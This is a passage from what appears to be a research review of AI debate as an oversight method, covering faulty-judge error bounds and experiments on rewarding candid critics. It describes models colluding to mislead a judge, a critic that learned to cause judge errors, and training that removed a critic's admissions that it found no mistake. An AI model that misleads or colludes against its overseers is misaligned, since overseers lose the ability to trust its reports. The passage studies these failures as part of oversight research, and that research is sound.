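In another example, competing debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while two who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperative debaters deserves more attention. But their example assumes that the cooperative debaters are trying to find the right answer, and two copies of a model that would both prefer the judge to be wrong could cooperate just as well to mislead the judge.

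Their results on faulty judges are probably more important for training. Let d be the most mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters would make with a perfect judge. If the judge gives the wrong verdict k times, there are cases where any pair of debaters makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. The long-run error rate with debate can stay well above the judge's error rate, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the label after each guess, it needn't exceed the rate of wrong labels. The MATS critic learned to cause the judge's errors, which is worse than this model allows for.

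### Whether anyone rewards a forthcoming second debater

None of these experiments rewarded the second debater for volunteering facts that hurt its own case, or counted how many such facts it withheld. Arnesen and colleagues counted quotations, but each debater chose them to support its own side. Guan and Hou's scoring rule did reward the second debater for stating its real belief as a probability, even when that helped its opponent, but a judge can't tell from a probability alone what evidence it is based on.

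The most relevant evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' experiment, in which training on the verdict removed most of the critic's admissions that it couldn't find a mistake. The judge learns something from these admissions. They describe the change from reading debates and don't give a rate. In preliminary tests, they also allowed draws, which might have made conceding less of a disadvantage, but this did no better than training without a critic.

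Kenton and colleagues came closer to rewarding candour in a side experiment, where they froze the first debater and rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the true verdict. The critic could then earn reward by confirming correct solutions as well as by refuting wrong ones. It improved only slowly, although in a separate run the same model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely. The method also requires the true answers, and it rewards a misleading argument as much as a sound one if the judge reaches the right verdict.
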